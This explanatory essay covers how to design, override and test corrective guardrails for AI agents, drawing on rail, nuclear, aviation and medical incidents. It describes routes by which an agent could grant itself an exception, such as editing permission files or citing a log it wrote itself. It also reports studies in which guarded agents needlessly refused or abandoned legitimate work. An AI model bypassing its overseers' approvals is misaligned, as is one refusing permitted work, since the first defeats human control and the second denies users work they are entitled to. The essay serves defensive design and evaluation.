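Every driver went through the stages in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of extra practice. The drivers also met the same kinds of danger each week and may have learned to expect them. This may have affected the braking times in particular, because drivers had learned they would need to slow down after abandoning a manoeuvre.

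The drivers rated their own understanding higher each week, but their trust and acceptance rose in the third week and then dipped slightly in the fourth. The dip was borderline statistically significant. Muslim and Itoh interpret it as drivers reaching a more realistic view of the guardrail. An operator who trusts a guardrail a little less after seeing more of its records may be making the same adjustment.

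#### What people stop practising

The month of driving can't show whether the drivers lost any skill, because none of them drove without the guardrail at the end. They might have become better at overtaking in general, or only better at overtaking with help. A fifth week without the guardrail, compared with the first, would have helped to tell these apart.

Attention can decline much sooner, as it did when drivers in Inagaki and colleagues' simulator came to rely on an alert. That lapse occurred within a single experiment, so it is weak evidence about skills that fade over months.

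Sarter and Woods give a reason to expect such fading. Well-designed automation handles routine situations, so people have to step in mainly in complicated ones, which each person rarely encounters. They recommend training people to apply their knowledge in realistic situations, because pilots who can recite facts about the automation may still fail to use them.

The skill an AI agent's operator may lose is often judgment. After a year of watching a guardrail correct suspicious payments, an operator may no longer be good at spotting them. Where stopping is safe, a designer could have the guardrail hold a small random share of cases for the operator to decide before seeing the guardrail's answer. This adds some delay, but it keeps the operator in practice and shows how often the operator and the guardrail disagree.

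### A record of each intervention

Sarter and Woods quote three questions that pilots commonly ask about automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add a fourth: how did it get into that mode? An operator who wasn't watching when a guardrail intervened has the same questions, and can find most of the answers in a record with five items.

Suppose an AI agent publishes a setup guide that contains a live password, and the guardrail cancels the password:

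| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent proposed or did | Published the setup guide at 14:02, with the backup service's password on page 3 |
| What the guardrail did | Cancelled the password at 14:03 and left the guide online |
| Why | The text on page 3 matched a live password, and the operator's rules say to cancel any password on a public page |
| What state remains | The backup service has no valid password, so tonight's 02:00 backup will fail |
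| Who is in control now | The agent is continuing with other pages, and Maria in IT has to issue a new password |

A notice such as "Security issue resolved" would be true but no more useful than the flashing light at Purley. The operator would probably discover the failed backup in the morning.

The reason should include the evidence as well as the rule. An operator who sees the matching text can check whether it was a live password or an example. On the 737 MAX, the useful evidence was that the two sensors disagreed, which pointed to a fault in the input to MCAS.

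The remaining state is the hardest item to fill in. A guardrail can reliably list its own changes if it records each one as it happens, but it may not be able to identify everything that depends on them. The existing AI models that Feng and colleagues tested found fewer than half of the duties that agents had left undone, so a model's guess at the consequences should be labeled as a guess. If the guardrail can't identify what else used the password, it should write that in the record, because an operator may take a blank to mean that nothing else did.

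Repeated corrections should appear as a single entry with a count. An entry such as "20 corrections in six minutes, all from the same sensor" helps people notice that the guardrail itself may be wrong, which they could miss if 20 separate notices made each correction look like a new event.

The guardrail should write the record, since the agent may have misunderstood what happened. The agent also needs a copy. If nobody tells it that the guardrail changed the recipient of a payment, it will tell the user that it paid the employee, and may base later work on that mistake.

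#### When to interrupt someone

Recording every intervention is easy, but reading all the records takes time. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the monitor raised 293 alarms. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each record would need almost two and a half hours to read them all, and two thirds of the records would be of false alarms.

The guardrail should therefore interrupt the operator only when someone has to act before a deadline or when the correction might be doing harm. The 02:00 backup justifies a message to Maria's phone. A guardrail that sent a refund to the customer's original payment method can report it in a daily summary, provided a mistake would still be easy to reverse by then.

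Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes through sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy. They also propose "history" displays that show what the automation has done and what it is likely to do next. These displays seem more useful for AI agents, since an operator returning from a break needs the sequence of events more than an indicator of the current mode. The predictions are less dependable, as Sarter and Woods acknowledge, because the automation's behaviour depends on events that haven't happened yet.

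The case for these five items comes mainly from pilots and drivers who were at the controls when the automation acted. They had seconds to understand what it did, but they could see and feel the effects. An AI agent's operator usually has more time but much less context, and may have to reconstruct an afternoon's work from text. These operators probably also need to know the cause and the remaining state, but designers would have to test how much detail real operators can use.

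### Handing control back

A correction ends when the guardrail returns control. In Muslim and Itoh's experiment, after the guardrail steered the car out of danger, it sounded an alarm and gave the driver three seconds' notice before returning control. While in control, it also moved the steering wheel to help the driver match the direction of the tyres, because otherwise the car could have swerved when the driver took over. The Ethiopian crew had no such help when they took back control, and the stabiliser was still pushing the aircraft's nose down.

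A guardrail for an AI agent should likewise inform both the agent and its operator of what it changed before it returns control. If it has restored 200 prices in an online shop, the agent's notes have to show the restored prices before the agent resumes, or it may change them again. The operator also needs to know whether the guardrail will act again under the same conditions. Otherwise, the operator may reapply the agent's prices and find them reversed a minute later, much as the Lion Air crew raised the nose only for MCAS to lower it again.

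Three seconds' notice is enough for a driver with both hands on the wheel, but an AI agent's operator may be in a meeting and unable to respond that quickly. Until someone accepts responsibility for the correction, the guardrail can pause any work that depends on it and let the agent continue with unrelated work. In the password example, the agent can keep publishing pages but shouldn't start a task that deletes files and relies on that night's backup. If pausing would be dangerous, the guardrail has to stay in control for longer.

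The record should name one person, as it does with Maria, instead of addressing "the operator". Sarter and Woods note that people find it harder to keep track of a system when colleagues can change it without their consent. If two people in IT receive the same message, each may issue a new password, and the second password will cancel the first.

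## Designing the override

An *override* is an operator's act of cancelling, resetting or disabling a guardrail's intervention. Without one, nobody can stop a wrong correction, but if overriding is easy, people will sometimes cancel a correction that was right. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the captain needed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The freight driver at Purley, however, would have been safer if releasing the brakes had taken longer.

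In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the guardrail corrects 95 genuine dangers and 198 harmless actions. Suppose the operator cancels 90% of the needless corrections, but also 10% of the necessary ones. Each needless correction does 5 units of harm, so cancelling about 178 of them avoids 891 units. Each necessary correction had a 90% chance of preventing 100 units of harm, so cancelling 9.5 of them adds 855 units. An operator who judges nine corrections in ten correctly therefore barely reduces the total harm. One who cancels 20% of the necessary corrections adds about twice as much harm as the override avoids.

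### The cooling that operators turned off

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators cancelled a correction that was right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the accident in the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, and the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) gives approximate times:

1. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators failed. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the control room's instruments indicated that it had closed.
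2. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. Two minutes into the accident, the pressure was low enough to start the emergency cooling pumps automatically.
3. No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core. The operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. That reading was high, so they assumed that water covered the core.
4. They wanted to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, so they stopped one emergency pump after about four and a half minutes and another after about ten and a half. They later ran the emergency cooling only intermittently.
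5. The main coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the operators turned those off too. Within two hours of the first failure, the core was overheating. Part of it melted.

The pumps had started because of low pressure, and the operators stopped them because of a high water level. The two readings conflicted, but nothing required the operators to explain why before they cancelled the cooling.

In its bulletin eight days later, the NRC told plants of the same make to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. Once low pressure had started the emergency pumps, operators could stop them only in two cases. In the first, two other cooling pumps were delivering enough water and the plant had been stable for 20 minutes. In the second, the emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the current pressure. If operators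 stopped the pumps and could not maintain that 50-degree margin, they had to restart them.

This rule still let operators turn off the cooling, but only on better evidence. Temperature and pressure together indicate whether the water is close to boiling, which the pressuriser level had not shown. The disadvantage is that cooling started needlessly could run for at least 20 minutes.

### Reset and continue

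When TPWS, the British automatic braking system, stops a train at a red signal, the driver has to call the signaller before moving again. In a *reset and continue*, the driver cancels the braking and drives on without calling. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015) counts 929 cases up to the end of 2014 in which a train passed a red signal, the driver did not brake, and TPWS stopped the train. In 41 of them, or about one in 23, the driver reset and continued.

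The Purley driver in 2006 used two overrides, and the time limit on the first helped to prevent a collision. While leaving the yard, the driver pressed a button that allows a train to pass a red signal with the signaller's permission. This override ends after one signal or 60 seconds, whichever comes first. It expired about a minute before the train passed the red signal at Purley, so TPWS stopped the train. RAIB found that TPWS would not have intervened if the time limit had been longer.

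The driver then cancelled that braking by removing and reinserting a control key, which restarted the cab's equipment. The approved method was to acknowledge the braking, call the signaller and wait for the brakes to release, about a minute after they came on. The train was moving again 52 seconds after it had passed the signal. It forced its way through points that the signaller had set for the passenger train. The signaller could not radio the driver directly, and stopped the train by turning the next available signal, at Purley Oaks station, to red.

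#### One valve for every kind of braking

Nine years later, a steam train approached Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire with 13 coaches. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) reconstructs what happened:

1. A horn warned of a temporary speed restriction. The driver was leaning out of the window to see past steam and smoke, and took 4.1 seconds to acknowledge the warning. The limit was 2.7 seconds, so the older warning system, AWS, applied the brakes.
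2. The rules required the driver to stop and call the signaller. Instead, the driver indicated to the fireman that the brakes had come on, and the fireman opened a valve that released them. The train had slowed by only 8 mph.
3. The driver missed the next signal, a yellow one warning that the signal after it was red.
4. The train approached the red signal at 53 mph. TPWS detected that this was above its 45 mph limit and tried to apply the brakes, but the valve was still open and nothing happened.
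5. The driver saw the red signal and braked too late. The train stopped 550 metres beyond it, across the junction. A passenger train had gone through 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal.

RAIB calculated that with a working TPWS, the steam train would still have overrun by about 420 metres but would have stopped clear of the other train's track.

The crew opened the valve to cancel one brake application, but this disabled all automatic braking by both systems until someone closed it. The lights and warning sounds in the cab still worked as usual. Neither the driver nor the fireman fully understood that opening the valve also disabled TPWS.

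A plastic seal was supposed to discourage crews from using the valve, but crews routinely removed the seals and nobody investigated. The recorder channel that should have logged the valve's position had not worked for at least ten months. Other recorder data survived for three earlier days on the main line, and crews had used the valve to cancel braking on two of those days. The three days may not be typical, but witnesses also described the practice. Their estimates of how often it happened ranged from almost every journey to two or three times in several years.

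The crews had practical reasons. The horn was hard to hear over the engine, so the brakes often came on when a driver had merely missed a warning. A steam train also takes a long time to get going again after it stops, which holds up the trains behind it.

In October 2015, a driver for the same company, West Coast Railways, did call the signaller after TPWS stopped another steam locomotive near Doncaster. While the driver was on the radio, the fireman switched the safety equipment off and on again, released the brakes and set the train moving. The driver noticed and stopped it. Britain's rail regulator then banned the company's steam trains until it had fitted the locomotives with effective protection against such interference.

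#### What the railways changed

The two accident reports and the Train Protection Strategy Group describe several changes:

| Why crews cancelled braking, or could | Change |
|---|---|
| Many interventions were technically correct but seemed pointless | Network Rail, which runs the track, applied to remove about 40% of the TPWS equipment at permanent speed restrictions, and began adjusting the equipment at the ends of platforms so that trains could pass it at 10 mph |
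| Every intervention meant an immediate call and a written report | The industry changed the reporting rules in 2005 to reduce disruption |
| One light had several possible causes | New trains have separate lights |
| Restarting the equipment released the brakes | A 2015 standard requires new and upgraded equipment to keep braking through a loss of power |
| Nobody tracked the seals on the steam locomotives' valves | West Coast Railways records each seal's number, requires crews to report removals and checks recorder data for every driver at least once a year |

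The first two changes gave drivers less reason to override TPWS but did not make overriding it harder. Drivers had often failed to report brake applications as required, and RSSB had estimated that applications were about three times as common as reports.

An earlier version of the panel with separate lights had improved drivers' diagnoses in RSSB's simulation tests. Designing an override well at the start is much cheaper than correcting it later. The Train Protection Strategy Group reports that the new panel added very little to the cost of a new train, but that fitting it to existing trains was not reasonably practicable, so each company decided for itself. According to Unipart Rail's *tpwsfour case study* (2020), enhanced equipment is required on vehicles built or substantially overhauled after 1 December 2012. Older trains may keep the old design for a long time, since RSSB plans to replace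 TPWS over about 30 years (*Train Protection Strategy*, 2024).

### Soft and hard limits in medicine

Hospitals use both easy and difficult overrides. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein, may have a soft limit that a nurse can exceed by confirming the dose and a higher, hard limit that the nurse cannot exceed. Prescribing software has similar "soft stops" and "hard stops". *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018) describes a soft stop as one that usually only needs an acknowledgement. Clinicians can override some hard stops after consulting an expert, such as a pharmacist, which is a useful compromise when the expert can answer quickly.

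Clinicians override most soft stops. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers in those studies, mostly pharmacists and physicians, checked the overrides against patients' records and published guidelines. The overall share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

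These ranges combine different hospitals and kinds of alert. One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, allows a better comparison because it covered several kinds of alert in the same outpatient practices. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate:

| Alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
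|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |

Clinicians overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. The override rate alone would not have shown this. A hospital could remove many of the allergy alerts, such as those for drugs a patient has already taken safely, and make the kidney alerts harder to dismiss.

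"Appropriate" describes the decision to override, and the patient may still come to harm. One of the most common reasons for an override was "will monitor", which protects the patient only if someone does the monitoring. Across the review, the share of appropriate overrides for drug interactions ranged from 0% to 95%, so the choice of alerts and criteria clearly matters. Five of the studies looked at harm from drugs, and Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides increased it in all five.

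*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at one hospital, where they were meant to reduce testing for the gut infection *Clostridioides difficile* in patients taking laxatives. Laxatives themselves cause diarrhoea, and 35 of 89 patients with positive tests had recently taken them. A soft stop made no difference to the hospital's infection rate, even though a physician contacted everyone who ignored it during the first six months. After a hard stop replaced it, the rate fell significantly.

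The hospital introduced one alert after the other without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. The measured rate also depends on testing, so if the hard stop prevented a test on a patient who had the infection, the rate would have improved while the patient went untreated. The Philadelphia trial of a nearly hard stop ended early because of delayed treatment, which shows why hospitals should count such cases.

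### Switching protection off on purpose

Operators sometimes need to disable protection before anything has gone wrong, for example to repair a sensor. Engineers call this a *bypass*. At Three Mile Island, valves on both backup water supplies to the steam generators were closed when the accident began. The backup pumps started within 30 seconds, but no water reached the generators until someone opened the valves eight minutes in.

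The NRC's bulletin required plants to inspect a safety system's backup and confirm that it worked before taking the system out of service. Plants had to tell the reactor's operators when the system went out of service and when it returned, and verify that it worked after maintenance or testing. They also had to lock certain manual valves in the correct position or control them in a similar way.

The time limit depended on how much protection remained. A plant without two full, independent backup supplies had 72 hours to restore them, and then 12 hours to switch to a form of cooling that did not need them. A plant without even one had an hour to stop the chain reaction.

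These rules, together with the signaller's permission for the TPWS button, cover what a bypass needs: someone to authorise it, a time limit, substitute protection, a visible status and a check that protection has returned. The steam locomotive's valve had almost none of these in practice. Nobody outside the cab knew it was open, nothing replaced the missing brakes, and it stayed open until someone remembered to close it.

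### Five decisions about an override

Suppose an online shop is holding a sale, and an AI agent cuts 200 prices by 30%. A guardrail wrongly flags the cuts as an error and starts restoring the old prices. The shop's manager needs to be able to stop the correction, so the guardrail's designer has to make five decisions in advance.

The first question is who may override the guardrail. The manager should be able to, being responsible for the prices and able to judge whether the sale is genuine. A colleague who only wants the alerts to stop should not, just as the fireman near Doncaster should not have been able to release the brakes.

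The second is what evidence the override needs. An approved sale in the company's calendar is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. But collecting evidence takes time, and a wrong correction may do damage in the meantime. The manager should be able to pause the price changes at once and then have, say, ten minutes to confirm the sale. If pausing would be dangerous, as with the reactor's cooling, the evidence has to come first.

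The third is how long the override lasts. Here it should end when the sale does. A fixed expiry is safer than relying on someone to turn the guardrail back on, but the override could end too soon, so the guardrail should warn the manager beforehand.

The fourth is how much the override covers. The manager needs an exception for 200 products at a 30% discount. Turning off all price checks would also let through a later mistake that priced a television at $3.

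Finally, the design must cover what happens after the manager overrides a correction. The guardrail may already have restored 80 prices, so cancelling the correction partway could leave some items at full price and others still discounted. The manager needs a list of those 80 items and a choice between reapplying the discounts and keeping the restored prices. The guardrail should intervene again only on new evidence, such as a price outside the agreed discount. MCAS repeatedly acted on the same false reading after pilots had countered it, whereas the NRC's rule restarted the cooling when a separate measurement showed that the reactor needed it.

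If the guardrail has intervened before an action runs, cancelling the correction can leave the action blocked while someone investigates, instead of releasing it. In the example that opened this section, each necessary correction that the operator cancels by mistake then loses only 20 instead of 90, because blocking still prevents 70% of the harm. The operator's mistakes lose 190 in total. Each needless correction that the operator cancels saves 4 instead of 5, because blocking also causes a small loss, for a total of about 713. The net gain from the override rises from 36 to about 523. Where stopping is safe, letting the original action run should therefore be a separate decision.

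### Approval prompts and permission settings

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A user who answers yes overrides the block. Permission settings extend that answer to similar actions, the rest of the session, or everything the agent does.

The broadest setting, which turns off every prompt, resembles the valve at Wootton Bassett. A user who is tired of confirming a harmless test command may choose it, and an hour later the agent may delete a folder without asking. The prompt should therefore first offer an exception for only that command in that project. If the user still turns off every prompt, the screen should keep showing that they are off, and they should turn back on automatically in the next session.

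A high approval rate does not show whether users are paying attention. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 30 of the actions are dangerous. A user who reads every prompt and judges it correctly approves 97% of them. A user who approves everything without reading approves 100%, including all 30 dangerous actions.

The developer should instead have someone review a sample of approvals for each kind of prompt, as the prescribing researchers did. If users almost always approve file searches and reviewers agree, the agent can stop asking about them. If users approve most changes to access rights but reviewers find that many were unsafe, those changes need a harder stop, such as confirmation by a second person. Removing unnecessary prompts also leaves users more attention for the rest, which matters if they tire as Turan's simulation assumes reviewers do.

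The medical figures don't predict how often people will wrongly approve an agent's actions. Clinicians usually have information about the patient that the software lacks, which is why so many of their allergy overrides were sound. A user who can't read code may have less information than the guardrail about what a command will do. For that user, a prompt that describes the effect ("permanently deletes 340 customer invoices") is more useful than one that displays the command.

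### When the agent asks for an exception

An agent that can't overrule a guardrail can still ask the operator for an exception. Suppose the guardrail blocks the $100 transfer because this Bob is an employee, but the agent has found a message in which the user promised to repay Bob for lunch.

Only the operator should be able to grant the agent's override request, so the answer should reach the guardrail by a route the agent cannot use. If the agent can type into the approval window, edit the permission file or use the operator's password, it can approve its own request. Restarting the guardrail must not clear a block either. In the incident near Doncaster, restarting the safety equipment cancelled the braking.

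The guardrail should write the factual part of the request: the amount, the recipient's account and the rule that blocked the payment. This keeps a mistaken or manipulated agent from describing a payment to a stranger as a routine refund. The agent can add its reason and a link to the message. The operator then approves one payment of $100 to that account within the next hour. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the approval no longer applies.

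Software can grant some exceptions without a person, provided it checks the evidence itself. The irreversible-action gate that Mao and colleagues tested allows a destructive action if the agent cites new, checkable evidence. The designer of such a gate has to make sure something other than the agent verifies the evidence, because otherwise the agent could write a log entry and then cite it to grant itself an exception.

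If the operator doesn't answer, the payment stays blocked and the agent works on something else. The agent shouldn't repeat the request without new information, since a busy operator may eventually agree just to end the interruptions. If the operator grants the same exception every week, the rule probably needs changing. The rule's owner can then allow payments, up to a set amount, to employees the user regularly reimburses, so the agent no longer needs to ask about them.

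## Testing a corrective guardrail

A company that keeps adjusting its guardrail's rules needs to know whether the guardrail prevents more harm than it causes. A corrective guardrail can go wrong in five ways, and a change that makes one kind of error rarer often makes another more common. Testers therefore have to count each separately:

| What to count | Example with a leaked password | As a share of |
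|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | The password stays on a public page | Dangerous actions |
| Needless interventions | The guardrail cancels a password that only staff could see | Harmless actions, and also all alarms |
| Corrections that fail | The old password still works after the guardrail cancels it | Genuine alarms |
| Corrections that cause new harm | The nightly backup used that password and fails | Corrections |
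| Useful work lost | The agent abandons the rest of the setup guide | Tasks |

A test should report needless interventions both as a percentage of harmless actions and as a percentage of all alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the 198 false alarms were 2% of the harmless actions but 68% of the alarms.

Missed dangers are the hardest to count because they raise no alarm. In that example, five dangerous actions were among the 9,707 that the guardrail didn't flag. A reviewer who checked 500 of those at random would have a 77% chance of finding none of the five. Testers therefore have to insert actions they know are dangerous and count how many the guardrail catches.

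A useful addition to such tests is to turn off each check and confirm that a known failure then gets through. Wu (2026) did this in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* with a program that reads the daily output of an AI agent system and flags text that sounds plausible but is false. In the same system, 67 other checks had once run for months without doing anything. Wu's program caught all six known failures in its test set but none of four new kinds, so a score based on past incidents can greatly overstate how well a monitor will do on the next one.

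False alarms and missed dangers can also have different causes. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed 575 errors made by a guardrail and traced 43.6% of the false alarms to harmless uses of sensitive tools. The missed dangers had more varied causes, and the most common, failure to recognise malicious intent, accounted for only 19.8% of them. More training examples of authorised work might therefore reduce the false alarms without helping the guardrail catch more dangers.

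### Scores that reward giving up

A guardrail that ends every task immediately has a failure rate of zero, and the guard that could only stop the car had a lower failure rate than ReGuard. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 60% of the benchmarks in its core set measure only unsafe behaviour, so they can't distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything.

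Suppose two guardrails each monitor 1,000 tasks. The first stops the agent at every alarm, and 5 tasks end in harm while 600 finish properly. The second makes corrections, and 10 tasks end in harm while 950 finish properly. The first has half the failure rate, with five fewer harms, but 350 fewer tasks finish. It is the better choice only if preventing one harm matters more than finishing 70 tasks.

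*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, avoids this problem by sorting runs into safe completions, correct refusals, unsafe completions, needless refusals and runs with no clear result. Keeping the last group separate prevents a crashed test from counting as a safe one.

A guardrail that blocks unsafe actions can also help agents complete more tasks. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, first ran agents with a guardrail that only recorded broken rules, then with one that blocked actions that broke a rule and gave the reason. On a test of in-car assistants, blocking raised the share of tasks completed from 59% to 72%. The share of tasks in which agents broke a rule fell from 21% to zero, but that was guaranteed because the same rules were used to block actions and to count violations.

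### AgentGuard's gains and losses

Dai and Wang (2026) went further in *AGENTGUARD* and judged what their safeguard had changed in each run. AgentGuard is a set of 15 rules drawn from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. It gives the agent the rules that apply to its current work but doesn't intercept actions, so it is weaker than the guardrails discussed so far. Their evaluation method would suit those guardrails too.

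Each of the 100 test tasks mixed legitimate work with one trap, such as an unsafe request or a command that didn't exist. Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with AgentGuard and three times without:

| Share of 300 runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something abnormal, such as exceeding its task | 69.0% | 26.7% |
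| Agent handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything went right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The fall in finished work could be due to chance, but the rise in needless refusals could not.

Three reviewers then independently sorted the 300 guarded runs by AgentGuard's effect. A run was a *safety gain* if AgentGuard prevented an abnormal action that occurred without it, a *safety loss* if AgentGuard introduced an abnormal action, and a *benign loss* if AgentGuard caused the agent to leave legitimate work undone. The reviewers found 129 safety gains, 139 runs with no effect and 32 runs with adverse effects: 25 benign losses, 6 safety losses and 1 run with both.

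Those totals understate the lost work, because 29 of the 129 safety gains also came with lost legitimate work. In total, 55 runs lost legitimate work, compared with seven that became less safe. Agents often recognised the trap and then gave up on steps that were still safe. Dai and Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is getting an agent to continue after a guardrail intervenes.

The reviewers worked from the prompts, tool calls, changed files and final state of the code, and settled disagreements by re-examining the evidence together. Their initial agreement on the effects was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But AgentGuard's instructions were visible in the records, so the reviewers knew which runs had used it, which could have influenced them. Agents also vary from run to run, so it is hard to be sure that AgentGuard caused a difference in any particular run.

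The ratio of about four gains to one adverse effect applies only to tasks with traps. If one task in 100 had a trap, 10,000 tasks would produce about 43 safety gains at the rate Dai and Wang found. If AgentGuard spoiled even 1% of the other 9,900 tasks, there would be 99 losses. The gains might still be worth more than the losses, but a tester needs ordinary tasks as well as traps to find out.

### AgentTether's helped and hurt tasks

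Running the same task with and without intervention gives a more direct comparison. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, did this with customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a bank. AgentTether diagnoses why a run failed and gives the agent guidance for another attempt. It can also intervene during that attempt by adding reminders when the agent drifts from the guidance. The researchers took tasks that had failed at first and compared guidance alone with guidance plus intervention:

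| | Tasks | Solved only with intervention (helped) | Solved only without it (hurt) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 83 | 13 | 3 | 0.021 |
| Retail | 26 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Airline | 14 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The significance test uses only the tasks whose result changed. If intervention made no difference, each of the 16 changed banking tasks would be equally likely to fall in either column, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time.

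The retail and airline tests showed no clear effect, but they were too small to detect one. The p-value can fall below 0.05 only if at least six tasks change, all in the same direction. One task changed in retail and four changed in airline.

The banking tasks that the guardrail hurt averaged 29.3 interventions each, compared with 11.3 for those it helped. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings about a necessary action can make an agent keep revising its plan instead of acting. With only three hurt tasks, the difference may also have arisen because difficult tasks triggered more warnings. Every task in the comparison had already failed once, so the results can't show how often intervention would spoil a run that was going well.

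### Judging what would have happened otherwise

Once a guardrail has corrected an action, nobody can observe what the original action would have done. Counting every correction of a genuine danger as a harm prevented can greatly overstate how much harm the guardrail prevents, as implanted defibrillators show.

*Sudden cardiac death after myocardial infarction* (Peek, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) pooled records of heart attack survivors. Among patients with weak hearts and a defibrillator, 18.4% received at least one appropriate treatment from it within three years. Only 3.4% of those with weak hearts and no defibrillator died suddenly in that time. The groups differed in other ways, and patients without the device were almost nine years older on average, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much we would overcount by treating every treatment as a death prevented. But, as Peek and colleagues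 note, many of the treated rhythms would not have been fatal.

A tester can sometimes recover the missing comparison by running the task again from a saved copy. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined when this is necessary. They had logs of 7,200 runs in which nothing blocked an AI agent's actions in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and they wanted to predict how much harm would occur under a stricter guardrail.

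The researchers could determine from the logs whether a run would have been harmful if the new guardrail would have changed nothing, or if it would have ended the run and the logs recorded when any harm happened. But if the guardrail refused an action and let the agent try again, the logs did not show what the agent would have done next. For one such guardrail, the researchers could only estimate from the logs that between 10% and 45% of runs would be harmful. They then restored the sandbox at each refusal and let the agent continue, which gave an estimate of 15.8%. In live runs, the share was 16.5%.

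A correction creates the same gap in the logs, because the agent continues from a state it never reached before. Testers can use saved copies to fill the gap for files and databases, but not for a customer who reads a wrong email.

When refusing and correcting are both acceptable, the guardrail can choose between them at random. Comparing the average results then shows which works better, even though nobody knows what would have happened in any single case under the other choice. The defibrillator trial compared its settings this way. When a danger is too serious to experiment with, reviewers have to estimate the outcome, and a report should keep their estimates separate from measured results, as *BLINDSPOT* does.

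### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a guardrail has corrected 300 genuine dangers and none of the corrections caused harm. If each had a probability p of causing harm, the chance of such a clean record would be:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If each correction independently has probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing 300 clean corrections in a row is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, 300 clean corrections still allow a harm rate of up to about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of clean trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models.

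Collecting the trials takes much longer than the number 300 suggests. In the earlier example, genuine alarms came 95 times in 10,000 actions:

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean corrections needed | Agent actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | About 32,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 320,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 3.2 million |

The calculation assumes the corrections are independent. If the 300 came in 30 batches of ten similar cases, with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, a standard adjustment that Kaur describes would reduce them to the equivalent of about 158 independent corrections. The limit would then rise to about 1.9%.

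Planting dangers in a test copy is faster, but the result applies only to dangers like the planted ones. Near misses also provide evidence sooner than accidents do, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues for cars. For a guardrail, a near miss could be a wrong correction that the operator cancelled in time.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no number of clean trials can put a limit on the expected loss if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. The designer therefore has to limit how much damage each correction can do. If a guardrail can move at most $500 per correction and at most 1% of corrections go wrong, the expected loss is at most $5 per correction.

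### Five stages of authority

A new guardrail should earn authority gradually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends moving from offline tests to silent operation, then to a limited release, with full use only after engineers have tested how to reverse the change. A corrective guardrail needs a few more distinctions. The numbers below are examples that a company should replace with its own before it sees any results:

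| Stage | Evidence needed to go on | Sign to step back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay past logs | It catches the known incidents, and false alarms are rare enough for correction to beat refusal | It misses a known incident, or the logs lack the facts needed to judge |
| 2. Run silently beside the live system | A month with no recurring false alarm, and it catches the planted dangers | The same false alarm returns, or planted dangers get through |
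| 3. Advise the operator | Reviewers find at least 95% of 300 proposed corrections right, and trials in a copy of the system confirm that they work | Operators approve without reading, or questions pile up |
| 4. Correct reversible actions | 300 genuine corrections without harm, and every kind of undo works when tested | An undo fails, the same correction keeps recurring, or wrong corrections exceed the limit |
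| 5. Correct other actions | For each new kind of action, about 3,000 clean trials, mostly in a copy, and a cap on the damage | One serious harm, or a near miss that nobody can explain |

Stepping back means returning to an earlier stage, or to plain refusal where stopping is safe. The guardrail has no authority in stages 1 and 2, so the company fixes the fault and repeats the stage instead of stepping back. Many guardrails should never reach stage 5.

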